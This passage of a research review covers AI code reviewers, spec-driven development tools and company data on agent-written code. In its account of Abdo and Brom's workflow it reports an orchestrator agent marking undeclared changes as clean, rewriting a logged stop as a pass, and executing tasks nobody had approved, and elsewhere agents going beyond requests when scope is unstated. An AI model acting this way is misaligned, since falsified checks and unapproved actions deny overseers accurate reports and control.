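Claude stated the wrong rule on fuel reserves as fact in all five reviews, which would have falsely reassured a user who didn't know the rule. Small clues also made a large difference. Amazon Q found the gas-trading error in all five reviews until Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at it.

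For the comparison "with a specification", Zietsman ran automated tests that he had written for errors he already knew about, rather than giving a reviewer the missing rule. The tests caught all 15 errors. This shows that a test for the right case catches the error, but not that a user would think to write that test. Zietsman describes the results as directional and not statistically significant. The errors were also chosen to probe the hypothesis, so the detection rates do not apply to ordinary code.

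Company-specific rules, such as what the shop manager counts as sales, are an even harder case because no model can have learned a rule that nobody has published.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

A written requirement does not make an AI reviewer reliable either. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches (proposed code changes) that agents had written for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The reviewers received the original problem report as well as the code, and could write and run their own tests.

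All 90 patches passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real problem reports. The researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mostly by whether they also passed a stricter set of tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
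|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Higher effort reduced false acceptances in every model, though for Sonnet the difference between low and high narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. For Opus, false acceptances barely fell between medium and high. The researchers preregistered only the Opus part, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

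A reviewer that misses almost half the errors can still be useful at ten cents a review. Shen and colleagues estimate that one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. At that rate, Opus at medium effort would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted from about 17% to 9%, but it would also reject 6% of the correct patches.

A second reviewer from the same model family would help less than one whose errors were independent of the first's. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors had been independent, about 13 of the wrong patches would have got past both, but 21 did (both figures calculated here from the published counts). This fits Zietsman's prediction about shared blind spots, but some of the patches may have been hard for any reviewer, or not really wrong.

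Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, concluded that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the problem report did not require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Excluding those patches lowers Opus's rate of false acceptance at high effort from 45% to 35%, or 8 of the remaining 23. With so few patches, the benefit of higher effort is no longer statistically clear. Nobody has checked these judgements by hand, and the judge was one of the models under test. The same uncertainty affects the correct patches, since 18 of their 27 rejections pointed to a real defect that Django's official fix also contained.

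Familiarity with the code did not seem to help. Opus could often reproduce the official fix from the problem report alone, presumably because it had seen the fix in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 31% when it could reproduce only part of it. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may compare a patch with the fix it remembers rather than check the code, though the problems it remembers could also be harder. Two of the three researchers belong to Trust My Bot, a project that uses AI review to screen code.

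Neither Zietsman's experiments nor this one included people who had to act on a review. A user can follow an "accept" or "reject" without knowing how to program, but that verdict may leave out useful information. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the written comments correctly described the defect. A user who read those comments could still have stopped the patch if they understood them and knew whether the defect mattered for their purpose.

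## Written specifications in practice: repositories, interviews and case reports

Because finished programs are hard to review, teams that use spec-driven development try to settle what a program should do before the agent writes any code. Someone still has to read the specification, notice mistakes and omissions, and keep it up to date as the program changes.

### Three levels and three tools

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes three levels of spec-driven development. In spec-first development, the user writes a specification for the task at hand and may throw it away afterwards. In spec-anchored development, the team keeps the specification and edits it whenever the feature changes. The strictest level is spec-as-source, where people edit only the specification.

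Suppose a developer maintains the shop manager's sales report and wants it to subtract refunds. This invented example follows the steps Böckeler described after trying Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025.

With Amazon's Kiro, the agent drafts three documents, and the developer reviews each one. The requirements document might contain:

```
Requirement 1
As a shop manager, I want last week's total to subtract refunds,
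so that I know how much money the shop kept.
```

GIVEN an order of £600 with £100 refunded
WHEN the report adds up last week's orders
THEN the order counts as £500
```

The design document would explain where the program finds the refunded amounts. The task list would break the work into steps, each labelled with the number of the requirement it serves. The developer would run the steps one at a time and look at the changes. If the agent had misread the request, the last line of the requirement might have been "THEN the order counts as £0", and the manager could have objected without reading any code.

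GitHub's Spec Kit starts with a "constitution", a list of rules that apply to every change, such as storing all amounts in pence. The developer then types commands in their usual coding assistant to produce a specification, a plan and a task list. Böckeler's folder for one feature contained eight files, including checklists of open questions and possible breaches of the constitution. An AI model interprets these checklists and may not follow them.

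In Tessl, each specification corresponded to one code file. To change a rule about refunds, for example, the developer would edit the specification and run a command to regenerate the code file. The file began with the comment "GENERATED FROM SPEC - DO NOT EDIT". Tessl could also draft a specification from existing code.

Böckeler classed Kiro and Spec Kit as spec-first. Spec Kit created a separate branch of the project for each specification, which suggested to her that a specification lasted only as long as the change it described, although GitHub called the specifications living documents. Tessl was the only one of the three that explicitly aimed to keep specifications over time, and it was experimenting with spec-as-source.

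Kiro and Spec Kit have since changed. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes Kiro as keeping one specification per feature and updating it, which makes Kiro spec-anchored in Böckeler's terms. Spec Kit lets each team decide whether to update its specifications or keep them as a record of past changes, though its documentation did not cover this choice until June 2026. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a release of Spec Kit from 28 October 2026, so GitHub was still developing it then. Böckeler tried Tessl during a private beta, and later versions may work differently.

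### How much a specification should say

Agarwal and colleagues collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories to find out how developers use specifications. Developers added 92% of the files in 2026. Many of the repositories were homework, copies or brief experiments, and one app-generating account had produced 13,749 of them. The researchers therefore analysed 266 repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") and at least ten commits to their specifications. About 89% of the files in this sample came from two tools, Spec Kit and OpenSpec, so the sample provides little evidence about Kiro or Tessl. The researchers also analysed Reddit discussions and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built and released a tool for spec-driven development.

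Most of the tool makers thought a specification should state what the software must do and leave how to build it to separate design and task documents. Most of the other practitioners put both in the specification. The researchers used a language model to classify a sample of 1,000 specifications, and they estimate that 77.6% of specifications contain implementation detail and 58.2% contain a section or more of it. Three-quarters of those with such detail name particular functions, files, data structures or library versions.

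Some users added this detail because they did not trust the agent with a difficult part of the work. Others supplied knowledge it could not infer, such as business rules or how the company's internal systems exchange data. But if a developer later renames a function, a specification that mentions the old name becomes wrong even though the program behaves as before.

An estimated 82% of the specification files were for new features. Practitioners usually skipped specifications for small tasks, bug fixes and urgent repairs. Such changes can also affect what a program does, so a repository's specifications may omit some of the program's most recent behaviour.

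In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to define what a good specification contains. They scored documents from 114 open-source projects on ten qualities, seven taken directly from an international standard for software requirements. They derived 40 practices from the best examples of each quality and sorted these practices into the four categories that give EPIC its name.

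| Category | What the writer should do | Example from a real project |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive | Give each requirement one clear meaning and a way to check it | Results must arrive within 5 seconds on networks of up to 500 devices |
| Precise | State assumptions, limits and unusual cases | A table of edge cases lists triangles with almost no area |
| Interpretable | Use the same names and structure throughout | A field has the same name in the specification, the error cases and the plan |
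| Compartmentalized | Separate what the product does from how to build it | The specification describes what a network engineer wants to look up, and another document covers the technology |

The researchers asked 15 practitioners to rate the practices, and a majority endorsed each one. One practitioner's team writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Another said that if the specification leaves a decision open, the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". But one participant thought agents could now work out measurable limits themselves, and another doubted that anyone would read all the documents agents produce.

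In the third of projects with the highest specification scores, 11.8% of commits were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. The code in the top third was also about 15% less complex by a standard measure. But an automated tool found almost the same number of bugs per thousand lines in both groups (0.235 and 0.248), and the evidence on security weaknesses was mixed.

Claudino and colleagues treat these results as hypotheses for further study. The median project in the top third had 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, and a larger team may write better specifications and review code more carefully. The researchers identified bug fixes by looking for words such as "fix" at the start of commit messages, so some of the difference may come from how projects word their commit messages.

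### Who writes and reads the specification

Users need to know what is in a specification for it to give them much control over an agent. Nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had an agent draft the specification from their description. Reading the draft could show them how the agent had understood the request and what they had not yet decided.

However, most who had not built such a tool read only parts of their specifications or handed the review to other agents. People who read them in full typically worked in organizations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In the public repositories, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications. The repositories don't show how many people read a file without commenting or discussed it elsewhere.

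In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied a university course in Latin America that required spec-driven development. From 29 September to 6 October 2026, 18 pairs of students each had to use coding agents to build an application of at least 100,000 lines. They had to write a dated specification for each part before its code, and label every commit with the agent that produced it and the specification it implemented.

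Agents committed 69% of the 277 specifications, students explicitly labelled three as handwritten, and the rest had no label. One prompt to an agent was simply "you can write the spec", and one pair used a single 66-word prompt to request a specification for every part of its application. The agents' specifications were longer than the unlabelled ones and more often included acceptance criteria (the conditions that the finished work must meet), so a specification could look thorough even if the student had not thought the problem through.

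Only 39% of the lines added to the repositories came from commits that pointed to an existing specification. This figure partly reflects record-keeping, since some pairs left out the labels or filled them in wrongly, and it depends heavily on a few large projects. Three pairs reached the 100,000-line target, all with the help of generated code that their applications never used. One linked 2% of its added lines to a specification and another linked none. The third linked all of them, although 99.5% of its code was filler, so even complete links do not show that the code meets the specification.

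Students edited only 12% of their specifications after work on the corresponding code had begun, and they added 14% to the repository in the same commit as the code. One pair asked an agent to write specifications that would look as if they dated from the start of the project, then rewrote the project's history to include them.

Of the 33 students who answered a survey, a third felt that the specification was truly theirs, and 48% agreed that they had noticed when the agent departed from it. More than half said they could not modify the code without the agent. One student recalled that the tests kept passing while parts of the specification had not been implemented. The short deadline and the line target encouraged shortcuts, and a team maintaining its own product would have more reason to be careful.

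### How specifications and code come apart

Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways in which code and specification stop matching. In "implementation drift", the agent departs from the specification while writing the code. For example, the specification may require the program to log users out after 30 minutes, but the agent sets the limit at 60. In "spec decay", the team changes the code later without updating the specification. For example, the team may decide that 60 minutes is better and change only the code.

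Practitioners reported both problems, but the repository data are not enough to determine how common spec decay is. About 81.5% of the specification files had only one recorded commit, but this does not necessarily mean they were neglected. OpenSpec creates a new file for every change and moves it to an archive when the change is complete, and the researchers' data do not follow files that move. To measure decay, the researchers would have to find cases where a program's behaviour changed and its specification should have changed too.

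Practitioners mostly described comparing code with its specification when they finished a change, and OpenSpec has a command for this. A later change can still break something that an older specification requires, especially if that change affects several features. Some practitioners built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by agents, but one participant's verification command worked only about half the time. Ambiguous requirements weaken these checks. When a check finds a mismatch, someone still has to decide whether the code or the specification is wrong.

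Abdo and Brom examined whether agents keep to an agreed plan. They designed a workflow for Claude Code in which the user approves, in order, a record of the main decision, a specification, a plan and a task list. An agent called the orchestrator then gives each task to another agent, the executor, with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project's files with an earlier inventory and should stop if it finds a change not declared in any task.

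Abdo and Brom used the workflow for nine pieces of work in September and October 2026. Five produced books or research documents rather than software. The orchestrator recorded 247 checks, flagged undeclared changes in 11 of them and stopped work in four. Most of the flagged changes had little to do with the executor. Six came from cloud-storage software, and others from requests the two researchers made during the work. The executor left only one undeclared change in the project folder.

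The orchestrator was less dependable. It recorded some undeclared changes as clean. In one case it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but work continued.

The user's approval did not always prevent changes to the plan either. The orchestrator once asked whether to keep or replace the figures in a book chapter, and took a vague reply as permission to replace them. It added four tasks to a list that the researchers had already approved. An agent that reviewed the documents objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to the executor within two minutes. The researchers later had the replacement of the figures reversed.

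Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users and had Claude Code analyse the logs. They never ran the same work without the controls, so they cannot tell whether the specifications and file lists are why the executor stayed within bounds.

They also summarize a 2026 case report by Abenhaim, in which an agent changed 189 files of a working 717,725-line product and no human reviewed the generated code. The agent wrote a specification and revised it in 14 rounds of comparison with the existing program. It then made the whole change at once and checked the new code against the frozen specification in 17 more rounds. The 31 rounds led to 201 corrections before a person ran the program.

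The repeated checks found many problems, but the number of corrections does not measure how many faults remained. The report's title describes the project as having "no test oracle", meaning no independent way to tell whether its results were right. The specification is therefore especially important, because a mistake in it could go unnoticed through all 17 rounds of checking the code. AI reviewers can also miss faults even when they have a written requirement, as Shen and colleagues found with patches for Django.

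### Reading documents instead of code

Böckeler's main objection is that these tools can give people more to read, and she wrote that she would "rather review code than all these markdown files." When she asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories (short descriptions of what someone wants from the software) with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit's documents repeated each other and the existing code. She thought she could have built the feature with ordinary AI assistance in the time she spent running Spec Kit and reviewing its output, and that she would have felt more in control.

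Even after reading the documents, the agent did not always follow them. In one case, Spec Kit's research notes described existing parts of the program. The agent took the descriptions as instructions and built those parts again.

A second objection to spec-as-source is that the same specification can produce different code, as Böckeler found by generating code several times from one Tessl specification. The differences may not matter if the specification settles everything the user cares about, but few specifications do. Suppose the one for the sales report mentions "last week" without defining which day a week starts on. The first version might count from Monday, and the version regenerated after the developer adds the rule about refunds might count from Sunday. The total would then change because of both the requested refund rule and the unrequested change of start day, and a test of a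 single refunded order would not reveal the change of start day.

Editing one line of code by hand leaves the rest unchanged, but regenerating the code can change other parts unless the tool preserves them or tests cover the old behaviour. Böckeler compares spec-as-source with model-driven development, an earlier approach in which programmers described software in diagrams or special notations and a generator produced the code. Model-driven development never became popular for business applications, partly because it was too rigid. She worries that spec-as-source could combine that rigidity with the unpredictability of language models.

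Defenders of written specifications reply that it is better to review specifications than code. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, argue that as agents make code easier to produce, engineers should put more effort into expressing requirements and evaluating the results. A developer can correct a misunderstanding in a specification before the agent has built anything on it. One of the tool makers whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found code review mentally demanding and said that reviewing a short specification had replaced it. The user also does not have to read every line with equal care, because the problem statement, main decisions and acceptance criteria express what the user wants, while much of the rest is background for the agent.

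This reply is more persuasive for people who cannot read code. The shop manager, unlike Böckeler, cannot choose to read a diff instead of the specification. But if the specification never mentioned partly refunded orders, the manager would get the wrong total, and the business users in Virk and Liu's experiments found such omissions especially hard to notice.

Defenders can also answer the objection about regeneration by adding detail and tests. Böckeler found that a more specific specification gave more repeatable code. But the extra detail makes the document longer, which worsens the reading problem. Acceptance tests avoid some of this reading because a computer can rerun them after every regeneration, but they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

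Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria even if agents produce everything else. Most participants who set or checked these criteria, or reviewed the agents' tests, did not describe verification as a problem, though this does not prove that their programs had fewer faults. The finding suggests that acceptance criteria are a manageable place for reviewers to focus. Writing or approving them also makes it less likely that an agent will carry one misreading into the specification, the code and the tests.

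### Work with and without a specification

None of these studies gave people or agents the same tasks with and without a full specification. Most practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this benefit from the improvement in models over the same period. One team that compared the two ways of working wrote on Reddit, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." It reported that runs with specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long.

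Larger comparisons may not test the same practice. Agarwal and colleagues cite Hill's study of 88,052 pull requests. That study relies on signs such as a linked issue or a reference to a design document, but a developer can link to an issue without writing a specification for an agent to follow.

Qu and colleagues tested one part of a specification, the statement of scope, in an experiment that Abdo and Brom describe. Claude Code, running GLM-4.6, worked through 76 pairs of scenarios. It never went beyond the request when the prompt ended with a statement of what it was authorized to do and what was out of scope, but it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed only that statement. This is good evidence for stating limits explicitly, at least with that model, but a few lines about scope are much shorter than the documents that Kiro or Spec Kit produces, and an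 agent that stays within its limits can still build the wrong thing.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of a written specification comes from the thinking people do while writing it. They propose an experiment with three groups working on the same tasks. The first would write a specification and give it to the agent, the second would write one but withhold it, and the third would not write one. If the first two groups did equally well, a few minutes of planning might be as useful as a folder of documents.

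## Company data and surveys on the burden of review

To study what happens when a whole company starts using coding agents, researchers use records that companies already keep, because experiments with a few dozen people cannot show this. The records include pull requests, review comments and tickets in Jira, a program for tracking planned work. They cover professional teams, where a colleague who can read code often checks it before release. Someone like the shop manager, who accepts a program in a chat window, leaves no pull request or review to count.

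### More code, longer reviews

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the data cover 300 million work events from 2021 to March 2026, at over 700 companies with more than 700,000 employees.

TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains the method. Chen and Stratton combined direct measurements of AI use with GitHub activity to date each company's adoption of AI tools. Because companies adopted at different times, the researchers could make a "difference-in-differences" comparison, which in its simplest form is

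effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

The subtraction removes changes that affected all the companies alike, but not changes that a company made when it adopted agents, such as a new rule about who must approve code. By the end of the study, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, so few were left for comparison in the last months.

| Measure | Change after a company adopted agents |
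|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Average time from opening a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Tasks and larger features completed in systems such as Jira | No statistically significant change |

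Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that the average time to merge rose from 7.03 days before agents to 10.48 days after, a 49% increase. (The article's opening summary gives 49% as the increase in comments, but its main text and other accounts put that increase at 35%.) A pull request can wait for days before anyone opens it, so the longer merge time may reflect queues more than slower reading.

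AI agents may have written some of the extra comments. By March 2026, they were writing about 23% of review comments, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). If the 35% rise includes those comments, and agents wrote almost none before, people were writing only about 4% more per pull request (this report's rough estimate, from 1.35 × 0.77 ≈ 1.04). The near-doubling in requests for changes is better evidence of extra human work, because Infobae attributes those requests to human reviewers.

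The amount of completed work may have risen modestly without the increase reaching statistical significance. But Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of tasks, which counts against the idea that teams were finishing the same number of bigger tasks. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the study with 500 companies, suggests that developers may have spent the time they saved on testing or tidying old code, which can be valuable without adding features.

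### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on its commercial AI tools, and the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

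Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Some of this rise happened across the company and may not be due to AI. To separate the two, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues in the same month. In simplified form, their preferred model is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + β₁ × (uses AI this month) + β₂ × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

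By April 2026, starting to use AI had added 0.11 to pull requests on the log scale, and accumulated use had added about 0.27. The total of 0.38 means that developers opened about 1.46 times (e^0.38) as many pull requests as they would have without AI, the study's main estimate.

The part for accumulated use is less certain, because developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written lines, so high output may be a cause of heavy use as well as a result. When the researchers compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, the average gain shrank to roughly 14% or 18%, depending on the method, and neither figure was significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

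Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

The number of pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, calculated here from the study's percentages.

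| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Those approvals don't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully. The share of pull requests covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. Shen and colleagues found that such reviewers can miss many faults.

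### How both studies can be right

Chen and Stratton counted completed tasks and features, while He and colleagues counted pull requests and had no data from an issue tracker. A team can merge twice as many pull requests without completing more features if each feature takes more pull requests or the extra ones repair earlier work. The company with the mandate may therefore have had the same trouble finishing features as the companies in the Jellyfish data, or it may have finished many more features.

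The companies also handled review differently. At the company with the mandate, AI took over much of the reviewing, and people let more changes through without comment. At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, people still did most of the reviewing and sent back a larger share of pull requests. Stricter review would hold up the extra code that the other company let through, though neither study tested this directly.

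How long developers have used AI may matter too. At the company with the mandate, output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI and took around nine months of use to double. Many companies in the Jellyfish data had adopted agents recently and were still working out how to use them, so their gains could still grow. According to Infobae, Chen and Stratton think much of the bottleneck could shrink if AI-written code improves enough to need less checking.

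The lighter human review did not produce an obvious rise in faults. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and the share that merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a more lenient reviewer also merges more. Reverts come later and depend less on the reviewer, but they reflect only the faults that a developer notices and fixes by undoing the whole change. They would miss the fault in the shop manager's revised sales report, because its total looked right.

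A developer who notices a fault may also repair it with a new pull request. Individual developers' bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all their pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging an AI-written change. This is some reassurance, but the test did not check whether the fix touched the same code.

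Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, even though they made up a smaller share of the work. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Reverts are a poor measure of outages, security weaknesses or how hard the code will be to change later.

### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to software that users can install. They combined records of AI use with GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers and matched developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. They studied autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone.

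The gains from AI coding agents shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing it. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

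They explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which human work limits what faster coding can achieve. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier replacement. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. If A is the AI's contribution, H is human effort and both start at 1, output is

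Q = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. The equal weights are invented for this illustration. Doubling A while H stays at 1 raises output by 21%, and no increase in A alone can raise it by more than 26%, while doubling both doubles output. In this model, a company with plenty of AI-written code gains more from freeing its reviewers' time than from writing code even faster.

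The estimate covers human effort in general, not just review. A team may also be waiting for a design decision, a security check or a customer's answer. GitHub releases are also an imperfect measure of finished software, because developers may update a website every day without ever making a formal release.

An early 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is still often cited against claims that AI speeds up work. METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects and randomly assigned 246 of their own tasks to be done with or without AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* recounts that the developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the company data, but the result applies to the tools of that time and to developers who knew their projects well.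 According to the writer Philipp Dubach, METR's later estimates do not reliably show how much current tools help.

### What engineers report

METR's developers misjudged their own speed, so surveys are better evidence of how work feels than of how long it takes. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In the same survey, 38% said review had slowed since they adopted AI, and 25% said it had sped up.

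Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The other 74% did not necessarily approve code they didn't understand, since some may have been fairly confident. However, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. The answers above make this figure less reassuring. A manual review could be a line-by-line reading or a quick approval like those at the company with the mandate. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

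CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if managers believe their reviewers are overloaded. In a survey by GitLab, which sells a software development platform, 85% of 1,528 professionals thought AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, IT Brew reports. The general complaint is consistent with the longer merge times that Chen and Stratton reported, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

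Most of these organizations also cannot easily check whether lighter review is hurting them. Kerner reports that 22% of respondents said their organizations tracked faults that reached users, and 24% said theirs kept no measurements of code review.

### Competing explanations

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes that practitioners propose. They sampled 3,100 Reddit threads and web articles, most of them by people who build software, and used a language model to label the claims. They then assembled the claims by hand into a causal theory with 67 relationships between factors such as review load, code quality and reviewers' skill.

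The simplest explanation is that agents write code faster than people can read it. Some practitioners add that the work has become less pleasant, because developers spend less time writing code, which many enjoy, and more time reviewing it. In open-source projects, a contributor can generate a poor change in minutes and leave a volunteer to work out what is wrong with it. Others worry about "comprehension debt", where developers who neither write the code nor read it closely stop learning how the system works and so would be less able to judge the next change.

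Some practitioners argue that people no longer need to review code because AI reviewers or the agent itself can do it. The study's central claim is that the team's expertise and how it organizes review, rather than AI itself, determine whether the outcome is good or bad. This theory still needs to be tested. It is based on public posts, which come disproportionately from early adopters and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of them.

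At the company with the mandate, the number of pull requests per reviewer grew, which fits the complaint about volume. Requests for changes nearly doubled, which suggests that the drafts also needed more work, although reviewers may have become stricter because they knew an agent had written the code. Merge times and revert rates provide almost no evidence about comprehension debt.

Researchers do not agree on whether human review is declining. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that in public GitHub projects, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, compared with about 14% by early 2026, which was close to the rate for human-written ones. At the company with the mandate, human review became less common over roughly the same period.

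The amount of review that agents' code gets depends on who counts as a reviewer. In the same GitHub data, the developer who had prompted the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou found a similar pattern in 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025, with a single developer both reviewing and fixing the agent's work in 78.9% of cases. Such a developer knows what they asked for, which a colleague may not, but is less likely to question their own reading of the request.

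## Experiments on learning from session logs

A session log records what a developer asked for and objected to, which a colleague who sees only the finished pull request has to guess. Researchers have used such logs to recover written specifications, to build simulated users for testing new agents, and to change a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what it writes). In each case, they treat the user's messages, and often the user's silence, as evidence of what the user wanted.

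### Recovering a specification

In spec-driven development, people write the specification before the code. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) reverses this order by giving a language model the conversation and the finished code change and having it write the specification. The specification covers the purpose of the change, the main design decisions and the facts that another agent could not find in the codebase, and it lists the behaviour that the program must have.

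To test the specification, a second agent tries to build the change from it. This agent has the codebase as it stood before the change, but not the conversation or the original code. The rebuilt version gets a score out of 6:

score = 3 × (share of tests passed) + 2 × (share of conditions met) + (1 if the whole change matches)

The tests come from commands in the session. The conditions are plain-language checks, such as whether the program counts a failed read separately from a failed delete. A model writes these conditions from the conversation, the code and the developer's own description, but not from the new specification. Another model compares the rebuilt code as a whole with the original and accepts a different design if it fits the conversation.

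Paltenghi and Chandra used 72 changes that developers at one company had made with a coding assistant. They use the term "vibe coding" broadly, for any change made through conversation with an agent, including code that colleagues reviewed and merged. On average, the rebuilt changes scored 5.06, and 54.4% passed all three checks.

| What the second agent received | Average length (characters) | Distinctive code terms copied from the original change | Average score |
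|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's description for reviewers | 2,129 | – | 4.23 |
| Short AfterVibe specification | 2,117 | 23.7% | 4.81 |
| Standard AfterVibe specification | 6,960 | 38.6% | 5.06 |
| Detailed AfterVibe specification | 11,836 | 62.6% | 5.55 |

The short specifications scored higher than the developers' descriptions, though the two were about the same length. The comparison is somewhat unfair because developers write those descriptions for colleagues who can also see the code. The detailed specifications scored highest, partly because they repeated so much of the original code.

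The tests are weak evidence that a rebuilt program is correct. When Paltenghi and Chandra ran them on the unchanged codebase, the tests passed for 58% of the tasks, often because they checked only something general, such as whether the program builds. An agent that did nothing would therefore score at least about 1.7 out of 6 on average (calculated here). The conditions were much better at detecting a missing change, and no task passed all of them on the old code. But when a model deleted about half of each change, the conditions still passed for 47% of the tasks.

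AfterVibe can also revise a specification after a failed rebuild, which raised the average score to 5.74. The revising model sees the original code and the failed check. Each task's score is the best of up to four attempts, so the average could not fall.

A high score shows that the specification describes the code well, but the code may not do what the user meant. Paltenghi and Chandra's requirements include any behaviour that the developer accepted. From the shop manager's session, AfterVibe might write "orders with a refund do not count towards the total". A second agent could then rebuild the faulty program perfectly, including its total of £10,900. The manager might still notice the mistake in that sentence without reading code. Paltenghi and Chandra hope that people will review such specifications instead of code, but they leave testing this to future work.

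### Replaying a session with a simulated user

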